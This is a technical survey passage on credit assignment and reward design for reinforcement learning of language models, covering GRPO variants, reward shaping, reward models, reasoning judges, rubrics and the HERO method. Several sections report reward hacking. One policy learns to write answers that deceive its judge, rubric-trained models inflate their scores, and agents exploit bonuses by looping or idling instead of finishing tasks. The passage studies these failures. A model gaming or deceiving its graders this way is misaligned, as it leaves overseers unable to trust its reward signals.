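The proof assumes that every token in the batch has equal weight and that there is one update per set of rollouts. R1-Zero and *DAPO* both split each set into 16 successive updates, so the equivalence is only approximate for them. More importantly, the equivalence depends on rollouts beginning with exactly the same text. Once a rollout's text differs from all the others, every later token gets that rollout's own outcome, as in the ordinary description of GRPO.

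While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Sullivan and Koller checked whether answers in the same group shared openings. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six had no shared openings, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. But a few shared words are enough to count, and they give the policy no information about a mistake made 50 steps later. The overlap also grew during training, as it does when a policy's answers become more alike. The theorem therefore weakens the claim that GRPO treats all steps the same, but it doesn't show that GRPO's implicit grades apply to the steps that matter.

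They also identify a weakness in GRPO: if several rollouts share an opening and most of them fail, it makes the opening less likely in proportion to their number, even if the best rollout began that way. The gradient is correct, since frequent openings affect the average reward more, but it can make a policy abandon a promising start before it has learned the right continuation. In a toy task with four left-or-right choices, the best path shared its first move with heavily penalized ones. In one version, models trained with GRPO found the best path early on, then stopped producing it. Dividing each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it raised the final rate of the best path from zero to 75%. On five mathematics benchmarks, this correction beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons.

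### Comparing actions from the same state

Agents offer more to compare, because two rollouts can arrive at the same web page after writing quite different text. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these meetings in a method called GiGPO. The software collects a group of rollouts as usual, finds every environment state that occurs more than once, and compares the actions taken there. Each action's score is its discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by a factor slightly below 1 for every step still to come. An action's total advantage is

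A = A_E + ω · A_S

where A_E is the usual advantage of the whole rollout, A_S compares the action with others from the same state, and ω sets the balance.

Suppose two rollouts in an online shop reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second, the agent moves on to the next page and never finds the product. With a discount of 0.95 per step, opening the first item returns 0.95, opening the second returns 0.86, and moving on returns 0. GiGPO subtracts the mean of these returns to get step advantages of about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. GRPO would give both clicks in the successful rollout the same credit. GiGPO ranks them correctly, though the mistaken click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

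This partly avoids the problem that limited the favourable theorem of Jia and colleagues, because GiGPO treats the page or room as the state, rather than all the text so far. However, the comparison ignores what the agent has already learned, which may differ between two visits to the same page. In tasks where states seldom recur, there are few visits to compare, and GiGPO behaves much like GRPO.

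*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that assigns credit without needing repeated states. HCAPO shows the model how a successful rollout ended and computes how probable each action is given that ending. If the average score in a rollout is 0.6, an action that scores 0.9 has a ratio of 1.5 and gets extra credit, while one that scores 0.3 has a ratio of 0.5 and gets less. Because the model only scores existing text, this step takes about 8% of training time. In the shopping task, agents trained with HCAPO needed about 5.8 steps per rollout, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. However, the credit depends on the model's judgement, and an action can look typical of success without having caused it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may judge less precisely.

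*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using only step-level credit learned from rollouts that already had outcome scores. The model performed only marginally worse than one trained on the outcome reward.

A verifier often knows more than it reports. A check on a flight booking, for instance, may test separately that the booking went through, that it kept to the budget and that the route was right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, trace each of these checks to the actions that affected it and shift credit accordingly, leaving the final reward unchanged. Someone has to build this link for each kind of task and confirm that the separate checks reproduce the verifier's verdict. Li and colleagues report these success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

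| Method | Source of step-level credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None beyond shared openings | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Actions taken from the same state | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| HCAPO | The model's view in hindsight | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| VICT | Checks inside the verifier | 91.0% | 81.7% |

GiGPO and HCAPO scored too closely on ALFWorld to rank, given how much results varied between runs. All three methods clearly beat GRPO without a trained step grader. But GRPO already succeeded more than half the time on both tasks, so these results are about telling good steps from bad ones, not about finding a first success.

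### When no rollout succeeds

The main objection to this approach is that it provides no learning signal if every attempt fails. Dynamic sampling discards the group. The implicit process reward averages zeros, GiGPO compares returns that are all zero, HCAPO has no successful ending to show the model, and VICT makes no correction when all the rollouts receive the same reward. Pu and colleagues' formula gives no finite answer if the pilot run finds no success.

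Supporters can reply that a policy seldom has a success rate of exactly zero, and that practice on easier tasks can raise it. On the combination lock with 20 switches, a policy that starts by guessing at random could practise on a lock with only the first switch, then add one switch at a time. It would succeed about half the time at the start of every stage, and the reward would still be pass or fail. But somebody has to supply a checker for each shorter lock, and together those checkers contain the same information as a reward for every switch. Many real tasks don't divide so neatly, and practice on easier tasks may not transfer to harder ones.

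Other remedies also use help from outside the outcome reward. *Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling wastes failed attempts, and proposes training on them together with rollouts from a more expert policy. Another remedy starts the model partway through a known solution, which requires having that solution. These remedies can leave the reward unchanged, but a developer who uses them is no longer relying on the outcome alone.

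How often the problem arises depends heavily on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, while models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Size was not the only factor. DeepSeek later trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics for about 10,000 updates, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version.

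*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that smaller models do better with staged rewards and extra exploration. Pu and colleagues would attribute the apparent need for staged rewards to too few rollouts. Sampling more rollouts is practical at a success rate of 5%, but at 0.1% their formula gives about 1,600 rollouts per prompt, and a few worked examples or a staged reward may produce the first success with much less compute.

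## The case for hand-written bonuses

Developers often know something about how to do a task before training starts. They know, for instance, that a coding agent has to find the faulty file before it can repair it. Reward shaping turns this knowledge into extra reward, usually with a few lines of code that take almost no compute to run. When every rollout in a group fails, a bonus can still separate those that made progress from those that didn't. The risk is that the policy learns to maximize the bonus in a way that makes it worse at the task.

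### How a bonus changes the goal

In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. In their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

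Klassen illustrates the problem with an agent on a short road. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 points for each step forward. One step forward and one step back now earn (3 − 1) − 1 = +1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth forever scores more than one that reaches the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the same pair of steps totals −2, and the agent loses points by looping.

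### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The developer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when there is no discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policy is best, even if the potentials are badly wrong. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy score highest.

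The reason is a sum that collapses. Over a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁ … s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of policy. The final potential can affect it, because the agent's actions determine where the rollout ends.

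*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of zero and no discounting, the agent gets a total of 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so it learns to prefer the state that gives no reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, even if it stops only because it reached a length limit. Any fixed number would work without discounting, but with discounting, a number other than zero would be worth more in short rollouts than in long ones.

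If the final potential is zero, the last step subtracts all the progress bonuses given earlier. The bonuses can still help an agent learn sooner. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that keep a running estimate of each action's long-term value, shaping has the same effect on updates as starting those estimates from the potentials. The bonus works as a first guess that experience later corrects. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so shaping doesn't help a language model trained with it learn sooner in this way.

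### What the theorem gives a language model

*HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on controlling the software around language-model agents, proves that with no discounting and a final potential of zero, a rollout's total reward is R − Φ(s₀), where R is the reward without bonuses and Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. Every rollout in a GRPO group starts from the same prompt, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean, and the constant doesn't affect the standard deviation. If the software compares whole-rollout totals, every advantage is therefore the same as it would have been without the bonuses.

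A coding agent might have a potential of 0.3 once it has found the faulty file and 0.6 once it has written a patch. If one rollout does both and then fails the tests, its bonuses are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6. Another rollout never finds the file and gets no bonus. Both total zero, so the model still learns nothing from the group. The developer could make the totals differ by leaving out the final −0.6, but then a failed patch would earn 0.6, which would change the goal.

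Some methods instead score each step by the rewards that come after it. From step t onwards, the bonuses add up to −Φ(sₜ), so the step's score is R − Φ(sₜ). The potential now acts as a baseline, like the average reward that GRPO subtracts, but it varies from state to state. Averaged over the policy's choice of the next action a, its effect on the gradient is

Σₐ π(a | s) Φ(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

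because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected gradient is therefore unchanged, but the noise in it may fall. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimizes the noise is the expected reward. If an agent has a 60% chance of success from some state and the potential there is 0.6, a success scores +0.4 and a failure −0.6, where they would otherwise score 1 and 0. The average squared score drops from 0.6 to 0.24. A potential unrelated to the reward does the opposite and adds noise, as *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out.

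Under this scheme, a step that raises the potential gets no lasting credit, because a later step cancels the bonus. Some trained step graders keep the immediate change in estimated value and leave out the cancellation, which gives a direct signal but loses the guarantee unless the estimates are right. Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the result for separate steps. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), this division biases GRPO's gradient estimate, whereas subtracting only the mean leaves the estimate proportional to an unbiased one.

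The theorem is therefore less useful for language models than its reputation suggests. The bonuses it covers can make step-by-step updates less noisy, but they can't rank the rollouts in a group where every rollout fails. Any bonus that ranks them has to change the objective.

### Format and length

Most bonuses used in practice change the objective, often on purpose. The most common type rewards correct formatting. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which trains models to correct themselves in Korean, gives +2 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, plus +1 or −1 for putting the reasoning between the required tags. A right answer in the wrong format scores +1 and a wrong answer in the right format scores −1, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one within a group. But a gain of two percentage points in correct formatting still offsets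 a loss of one point in accuracy in the policy's average reward. Once every rollout has the right format, the bonus is the same for all of them and GRPO cancels it.

*Think Natively* (2025), which trains models to reason in several languages, adds rewards for staying in the language of the question and for reasoning that matches the English version. *BLPO* (2026), a method for agents, includes the format penalty in the total reward for the whole rollout, so one badly formatted action lowers the advantage of every decision in it.

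Length penalties are riskier. If a penalty applies to every answer, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage in an all-fail group, and training pushes the model toward short, wrong answers. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by penalizing only correct outputs. There is no penalty up to 512 tokens, and it then rises steadily to 0.5 at 2,048 tokens. A wrong output gets zero whatever its length. The model's average output fell from 1,900 tokens to 930 during reinforcement learning, while its accuracy rose.

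Even this careful version no longer rewards accuracy alone. A method that always works but needs 2,048 tokens earns an average reward of 0.5, while a short method that works 60% of the time earns 0.6. A developer may want to trade some accuracy for shorter answers, since long answers cost money.

### Partial credit

Partial credit changes the objective more directly, because it rewards failed attempts. The film-quotation experiment described earlier used edit distance to give partial credit. Clay and colleagues divide the number of edits needed by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. The target begins "life is like a box of chocolates". An attempt whose only error is "was" instead of "is" needs two edits in 69 characters, so it scores 0.97.

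Edit distance helped when success was rare but not absent. The small model described earlier, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from 0.5% to nearly 50%. One with 1.5 billion started at 0.3% and reached only 7%, compared with 0.7% under pass-or-fail. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 3.5% and learned the quotation almost perfectly under either reward, although under pass-or-fail it first plateaued for about 40 steps. An 8-billion-parameter model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples stayed at zero under both rewards.

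That last result is surprising, because edit distance gives almost any two sentences different scores. A likely explanation is that the policy isn't necessarily more likely to reach the target from a sentence that shares more letters with it. A dense reward helps only if the policy can make the successive improvements it rewards.

Clay and colleagues wrote bonuses by hand for a single problem from AIME 2025, which asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. They listed five milestones in the solution and had a larger language model check each finished attempt for them. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with larger rewards for the later steps so that the policy would learn to go beyond the easy early ones. The right answer, 117, earned 1, and 118, which comes from counting one pair twice, earned 0.6. Attempts lost 0.3 for looping, because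 policies trained on partial credit often repeat steps that have already earned it, as in the bicycle example. They lost 0.5 for omitting the answer box.

The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a pass-or-fail reward and 92.2% after training with milestone rewards. A copy that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the right answer never solved it under either reward. Its average milestone reward still rose to about 0.6, which they interpret as relearning the intermediate steps. But the near miss also receives a reward of exactly 0.6, so the policy may have converged on it instead.

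These experiments show that accurate partial credit can teach a behaviour that outcome rewards barely teach. Clay and colleagues already knew the solution when they wrote the milestones, and they tested the model on the same problem, so the results don't show that partial credit makes a model better at mathematics.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tried bonuses on more tasks, though the agents were small networks in grid worlds and a language model wrote the reward code. In one task, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without bonuses and 97.6% of the time with bonuses that the language model had revised after short trial runs. Bonuses written in one attempt lowered success from 99.8% to 85.3% on a smaller version of the same task, and from 64.4% to 38.2% on a task with a gap in a field of lava.

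One common fault was reward flooding, in which the agent accumulates bonuses without finishing the task. Giving the bonus for each milestone only once prevents this. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which rollouts the agent prefers, and that a bonus on every step can encourage the agent to delay finishing.

### A shaped reward that lost to a sparse one

*ACE-SQL* offers a direct comparison on the practical task of turning questions into database queries. A single 8-billion-parameter model acts first as a retriever, selecting the database columns a query will need, and then as a generator, writing the query using only those columns. The system records which sets of columns have appeared in correct queries and uses the most frequent set as the retriever's target.

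The sparse reward pays the retriever only for selecting exactly that set. The shaped one is

coverage − 0.5 × noise

Coverage is the largest share of any successful set of columns that the selection includes. Noise is the share of selected columns that have never appeared in a successful query. If a query needs four columns and the retriever finds three, the shaped reward is 0.75 and the sparse reward is zero. The generator may be unable to write a correct query without the fourth column, so the shaped reward can be high for a useless selection. The retriever can also get the full shaped reward by selecting every column that has ever appeared in a successful query.

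| Training | Correct queries | Correct queries when another model uses the selected columns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| With shaped retriever reward | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| With sparse retriever reward | 65.3% | 64.2% |

The shaped reward made the retriever slightly better but the whole system worse than before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The retriever may have converged on selections that look reasonable but are incomplete. And because the shaped reward varied more often, the retriever's gradients were about twice as large as the generator's for much of training, so they dominated the updates to their shared parameters.

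This is evidence against one formula in an unusual system. The second explanation wouldn't apply to a model with only one role. Chen and colleagues also kept only questions with 2 to 14 correct queries out of 16 trials, which removed the questions where a sparse reward is least useful.

### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, by the independent researcher Yu Wang, contains the most detailed warning about small bonuses. It covers 74 training arms, each a run with a particular setup, and Wang registered predictions before the corresponding runs finished. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.

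Most of the runs used ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted a few features of what it would see next, such as its location, and a rule scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. The bonuses telescoped, so their total over a rollout lay between −0.1 and +0.1, while the reward for completing the task was 10. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

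Every run that kept both this bonus and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation failed. Training stalled in the synthetic environment, where success was low from the start, and eleven other runs collapsed. On ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.6% success at training step 20 but had fallen to zero by step 65. The smallest model was at zero by step 30. The agents ended up predicting their next observation perfectly, but they used all 50 steps without completing any tasks.

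The cause is a cancellation. In an all-fail group, the bonuses are the only difference between the rollouts. If λ is the size of the bonus and s is what it measures, GRPO computes (λs − λs̄) / (λσₛ), where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of s in the group, and λ cancels. Here are three groups of four rollouts:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
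| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 10.4 | 2.75 | 4.42 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, +1.73 |

Making the bonus ten times smaller changes nothing in a group where every rollout fails. In the last group, where one rollout succeeds, the bonuses hardly matter, so the bonus has the most influence when the policy is failing. Rewarding predictability drew the agents towards familiar places, so they completed fewer tasks, and in more groups every rollout failed. Wang tried bonus sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time.

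The software made the effect stronger because it compared all the individual steps in a group, up to 200 of them, instead of the four rollout totals. The bonuses for single steps kept varying even though their sum was small. The largest advantages were between 5 and 9 in size, whereas comparing four totals could not have produced an advantage as large as 2.

Removing the division prevented the collapse. The advantages from bonuses then stayed near 0.1 in size, and a success again counted for far more. Dropping all-fail groups from the update also worked, though less well. Wang tested the final 4-billion-parameter models on 140 games:

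| Training | Divides by standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus (average of three runs) | Yes | 44.1% |
| Bonus | Yes | 0.7% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups dropped | Yes | 40.7% |
| Bonus | No | 52.9% |
| No bonus | No | 57.9% |

Even where the bonus did no harm, it had no measurable benefit. The fix also had to come early, because removing the division after a collapse left success at zero. Fading the bonus out slowly failed too, but fading it out during the early period of improvement left the model at about 40% success.

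Other comparisons point to the same cause. GiGPO, which also divides by a spread within groups, collapsed, while PPO and two methods that don't divide by a group's own spread did not. Random bonuses with the same variance, which the agent couldn't control, cut success to 23% but never locked it at zero, so the collapse seems to need a bonus that the policy can learn to exploit. In WebShop, the bonus cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and success was 59.4% once Wang removed the division.

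Wang also trained the model to imitate the text of correct predictions, separately from the reward. This raised average success at 4 billion parameters to 59.5%, but training on shuffled or random text did at least as well. The benefit apparently came from the extra training update and had little to do with learning to predict. At 8 billion parameters, success collapsed to zero in two of the three runs that used correct predictions.

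The study tested only one family of models, one agent framework and one kind of prediction bonus, with about a quarter of the usual training budget. Most arms ran only once, and healthy runs that differed only in their random seed could be 17 points apart, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. Pooling steps may also make the collapse faster or more severe than it would be in other software.

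The study also doesn't refute Ng and colleagues' theorem. Wang notes that the theorem doesn't apply, because the potential depended on the policy's own predictions. The final potential wasn't fixed at zero either, so an agent could gain a little by ending on a good prediction.

The same amplification can also be useful. In the earlier coding example, where no program passed every test, the staged score produced advantages from −2.09 to +1.34 because GRPO divided by a small standard deviation. Dividing the score for every stage by ten would have left those advantages unchanged. So when all attempts fail, making a bonus small does not limit its effect under GRPO, and the behaviour it rewards has to be a real step towards success.

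## The case for learned models that grade whole answers

Hand-written bonuses require somebody to describe progress in code, which nobody can do for a comforting letter to a friend. A reward model, which is trained to predict how good a whole answer is, can score such a letter. It can also help on tasks that a program can check. It still gives only one score per rollout, but when every attempt in a group fails the check, it can rank an attempt that goes wrong only in the last line above the others, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from.

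A reward model may also accept correct answers that a verifier rejects. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-based verifiers on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The strictest verifier accepted 10% of the correct answers, and the best accepted 68%.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from pairwise preferences. A person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of feedback is much easier to get from experts than a precise formula for a vague goal. The developers then take a language model, replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that outputs a single number r, and train the model to predict which answer was picked.

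The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and the training loss for each pair is

loss = −log P(the preferred answer beats the other)

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.82. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.20 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores in the other direction about 4.5 times as strongly.

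Each label records only which of two answers a labeller preferred, but the trained model's scores also reflect how strong the preference is. If 82% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is smallest when A's score is about 1.5 higher than B's, and a larger majority makes the best gap larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. This suits GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

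### Judges that reason before scoring

A reward model of this kind uses about as much computation on a greeting as on a long proof. A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. According to *J1* (2025), such a judge may list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it is comparing.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained judges this way with GRPO itself. The judge reads a question and two answers, reasons, and names the better one. It gets +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 if not, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning. The paper also trained a second judge on the same data to answer immediately. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first was right 98.3% of the time and the direct one 90.9%. But on the harder chat questions, the direct judge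 was right more often, 85.1% to 81.1%. Reasoning seems to help most where a judge can work out which answer is correct.

It also takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 verdicts, each with its own chain of reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had their judges score answers one at a time, and still used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ideal judge and trained smaller ones to match it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter judge reached 80 with about 43 tokens of reasoning, 86 with 200 and 89 with 980.

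A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason reached 88, almost equal to the judges that reasoned, but the two kinds had very different effects on the policies trained with them. With judges that didn't reason, the ideal judge's scores eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. With the judges that reasoned longest, the ideal judge's scores kept rising too, but on inspection one of the strongest policies had learned to write answers that deceive judges.

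Part of the problem may be how judges learn. A judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck, which rarely happens with the final answer to a mathematics problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' explanations with critiques written by people and found that, even with leading models, 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed explanation. Judges trained with an added reward for making the same main points as the human critique were more accurate than judges rewarded for the verdict alone.

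### Rubrics

A rubric splits quality into weighted items that a judge can check one by one. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary verifier is a rubric with a single item, correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

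Rubrics help weak judges most. When Liu and colleagues gave an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by their ideal judge, its agreement with the ideal judge rose from 42 to 61. For a judge already trained on the task, rubrics raised agreement only from 88 to 90, and policies trained with this judge still deteriorated in the end.

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on rubric scores, then had other models compare their answers with the original model's. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in one such comparison, a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's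 weight went to items that rewarded including something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also much less concise and somewhat less accurate.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A grader can rank answers perfectly and still provide a weak training signal. Suppose a policy writes four answers, and one grader scores them, from best to worst, 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Another grader scores the same answers 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which puts the middle two in the wrong order. If the software computes advantages only by subtracting the mean, the best answer gets an advantage of 0.015 from the accurate grader and 0.425 from the other, about 28 times as much. After the same number of small updates, the policy will probably have improved more with the less accurate grader.

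Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. Reward variance measures how far apart a grader's scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the grader is. It also means that the best grader depends on the policy, since a grader may separate one model's answers well and give another model's answers nearly the same score.

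To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using an existing reward model in place of true human preferences. One grader was a copy of that reward model with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts. It ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.111. Another grader correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, but its variance was 0.630. The less accurate grader raised the true score considerably faster. Its advantage was greatest early in training, because an inaccurate grader's gains later level off and may reverse.

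The experiment used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would remove this handicap, just as it cancels out a bonus's small size. In the example with four answers, the best answer would get +1.34 from the accurate grader and +1.40 from the other. Training with the accurate grader would then work better.

But GRPO can't learn from a grader that gives every answer the same score, which may often happen when a judge can give only whole numbers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues reduced such ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge is split 60–40 between 7 and 8 for one answer and 80–20 for another, the scores become 7.4 and 7.2. But a gap that small may be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's estimate of the update is inversely proportional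 to the reward variance.

It is better to start with a grader that can tell the policy's own answers apart. Razin and colleagues found that a grader trained only on pairs of answers written by the policy had twice the reward variance of one trained only on other models' answers, and ranked the policy's answers more accurately.

### Anchoring the score

The main objection to learned graders is that they have their own biases. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and their verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Specialized reward models make mistakes too. The one that Tao and colleagues tested on the 250 awkward problems could accept 92% of correct answers only at a threshold that also accepted 46% of wrong ones. A policy tends to find such mistakes during training.

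The strongest reply is to have the grader check answers against something it can't change, which for open-ended tasks can be a reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 judges reference answers from a stronger model, with detailed instructions on how to use them. The judges' average agreement with human choices was 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt without references and 74.0% for that prompt with references but no detailed instructions. Models that used these judgements to choose their own training examples improved by about 4 to 5 points more on two benchmarks than models whose judges had no reference. The models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so this doesn't show how reliable the judges would be as a reward in online reinforcement learning.

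Where a verifier exists, it can set limits on the learned score. This is the idea behind HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose. It works in three steps:

1. The verifier divides a group's answers into right and wrong.
2. The software rescales the reward-model scores separately within each set. Wrong answers get rewards between −α and +α, and right ones between 1 − β and 1 + β.
3. GRPO computes advantages from the rescaled rewards.

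For problems that are easy to check, α and β are both 0.05. The highest possible reward for a wrong answer is then 0.05 and the lowest for a right one is 0.95, so no score from the reward model can put a wrong answer ahead. This holds whenever α + β is less than 1. Here is a hypothetical group of four:

| Answer | Verifier | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with reward model alone |
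|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 7 | 0.05 | −0.44 | +1.50 |
| B | Right | 4 | 0.95 | +1.73 | +0.12 |
| C | Wrong | 3 | −0.02 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| D | Wrong | 1 | −0.05 | −0.68 | −1.27 |

Using the reward model alone would mainly reinforce answer A, which is wrong. Adding a point for correctness wouldn't fix this, since A would still lead 7 to 5. HERO reinforces only B, and uses the reward model's scores only to set how strongly to discourage the others.

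Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems at a time and tested it on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two without. On the latter, a language model compared each answer with a reference. The table gives average scores:

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
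| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every row, and also with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. Its lead was largest after training on problems the verifier could check, even on tests whose answers the verifier could not check. This suggests that anchoring rewards to the verifier helps more than the extra detail from the learned model. But the hard-to-check training problems were ones where a generated answer had failed the verifier, so some may also have been harder to solve.

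The bands matter more than simply having both signals. Weighted sums of the two rewards scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easily checked tests, hardly better than the verifier alone. A reward model ten times larger made little difference. *G3PO* (2026) found the same pattern with a model that grades steps. Mixing that model's scores with correctness brought little or no gain under GRPO, while ranking by correctness first and the learned score second improved results on every benchmark.

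HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely, which raised the average on the easily checked tests from 60.8 to 62.0. The published formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight. GRPO would cancel this weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the weight can affect training only if the software applies it to the advantages afterwards.

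When every answer is wrong, the same division means the width of the band doesn't matter, just as the size of the bonus didn't matter in the Dark Room study. If answer B in the example had also failed, the four advantages would equal those in the last column. Much of HERO's benefit still seems to come from grading wrong answers. A version that graded wrong answers but gave all right answers the same reward scored 61.4 on the easily checked tests, compared with 62.0 for the full method.

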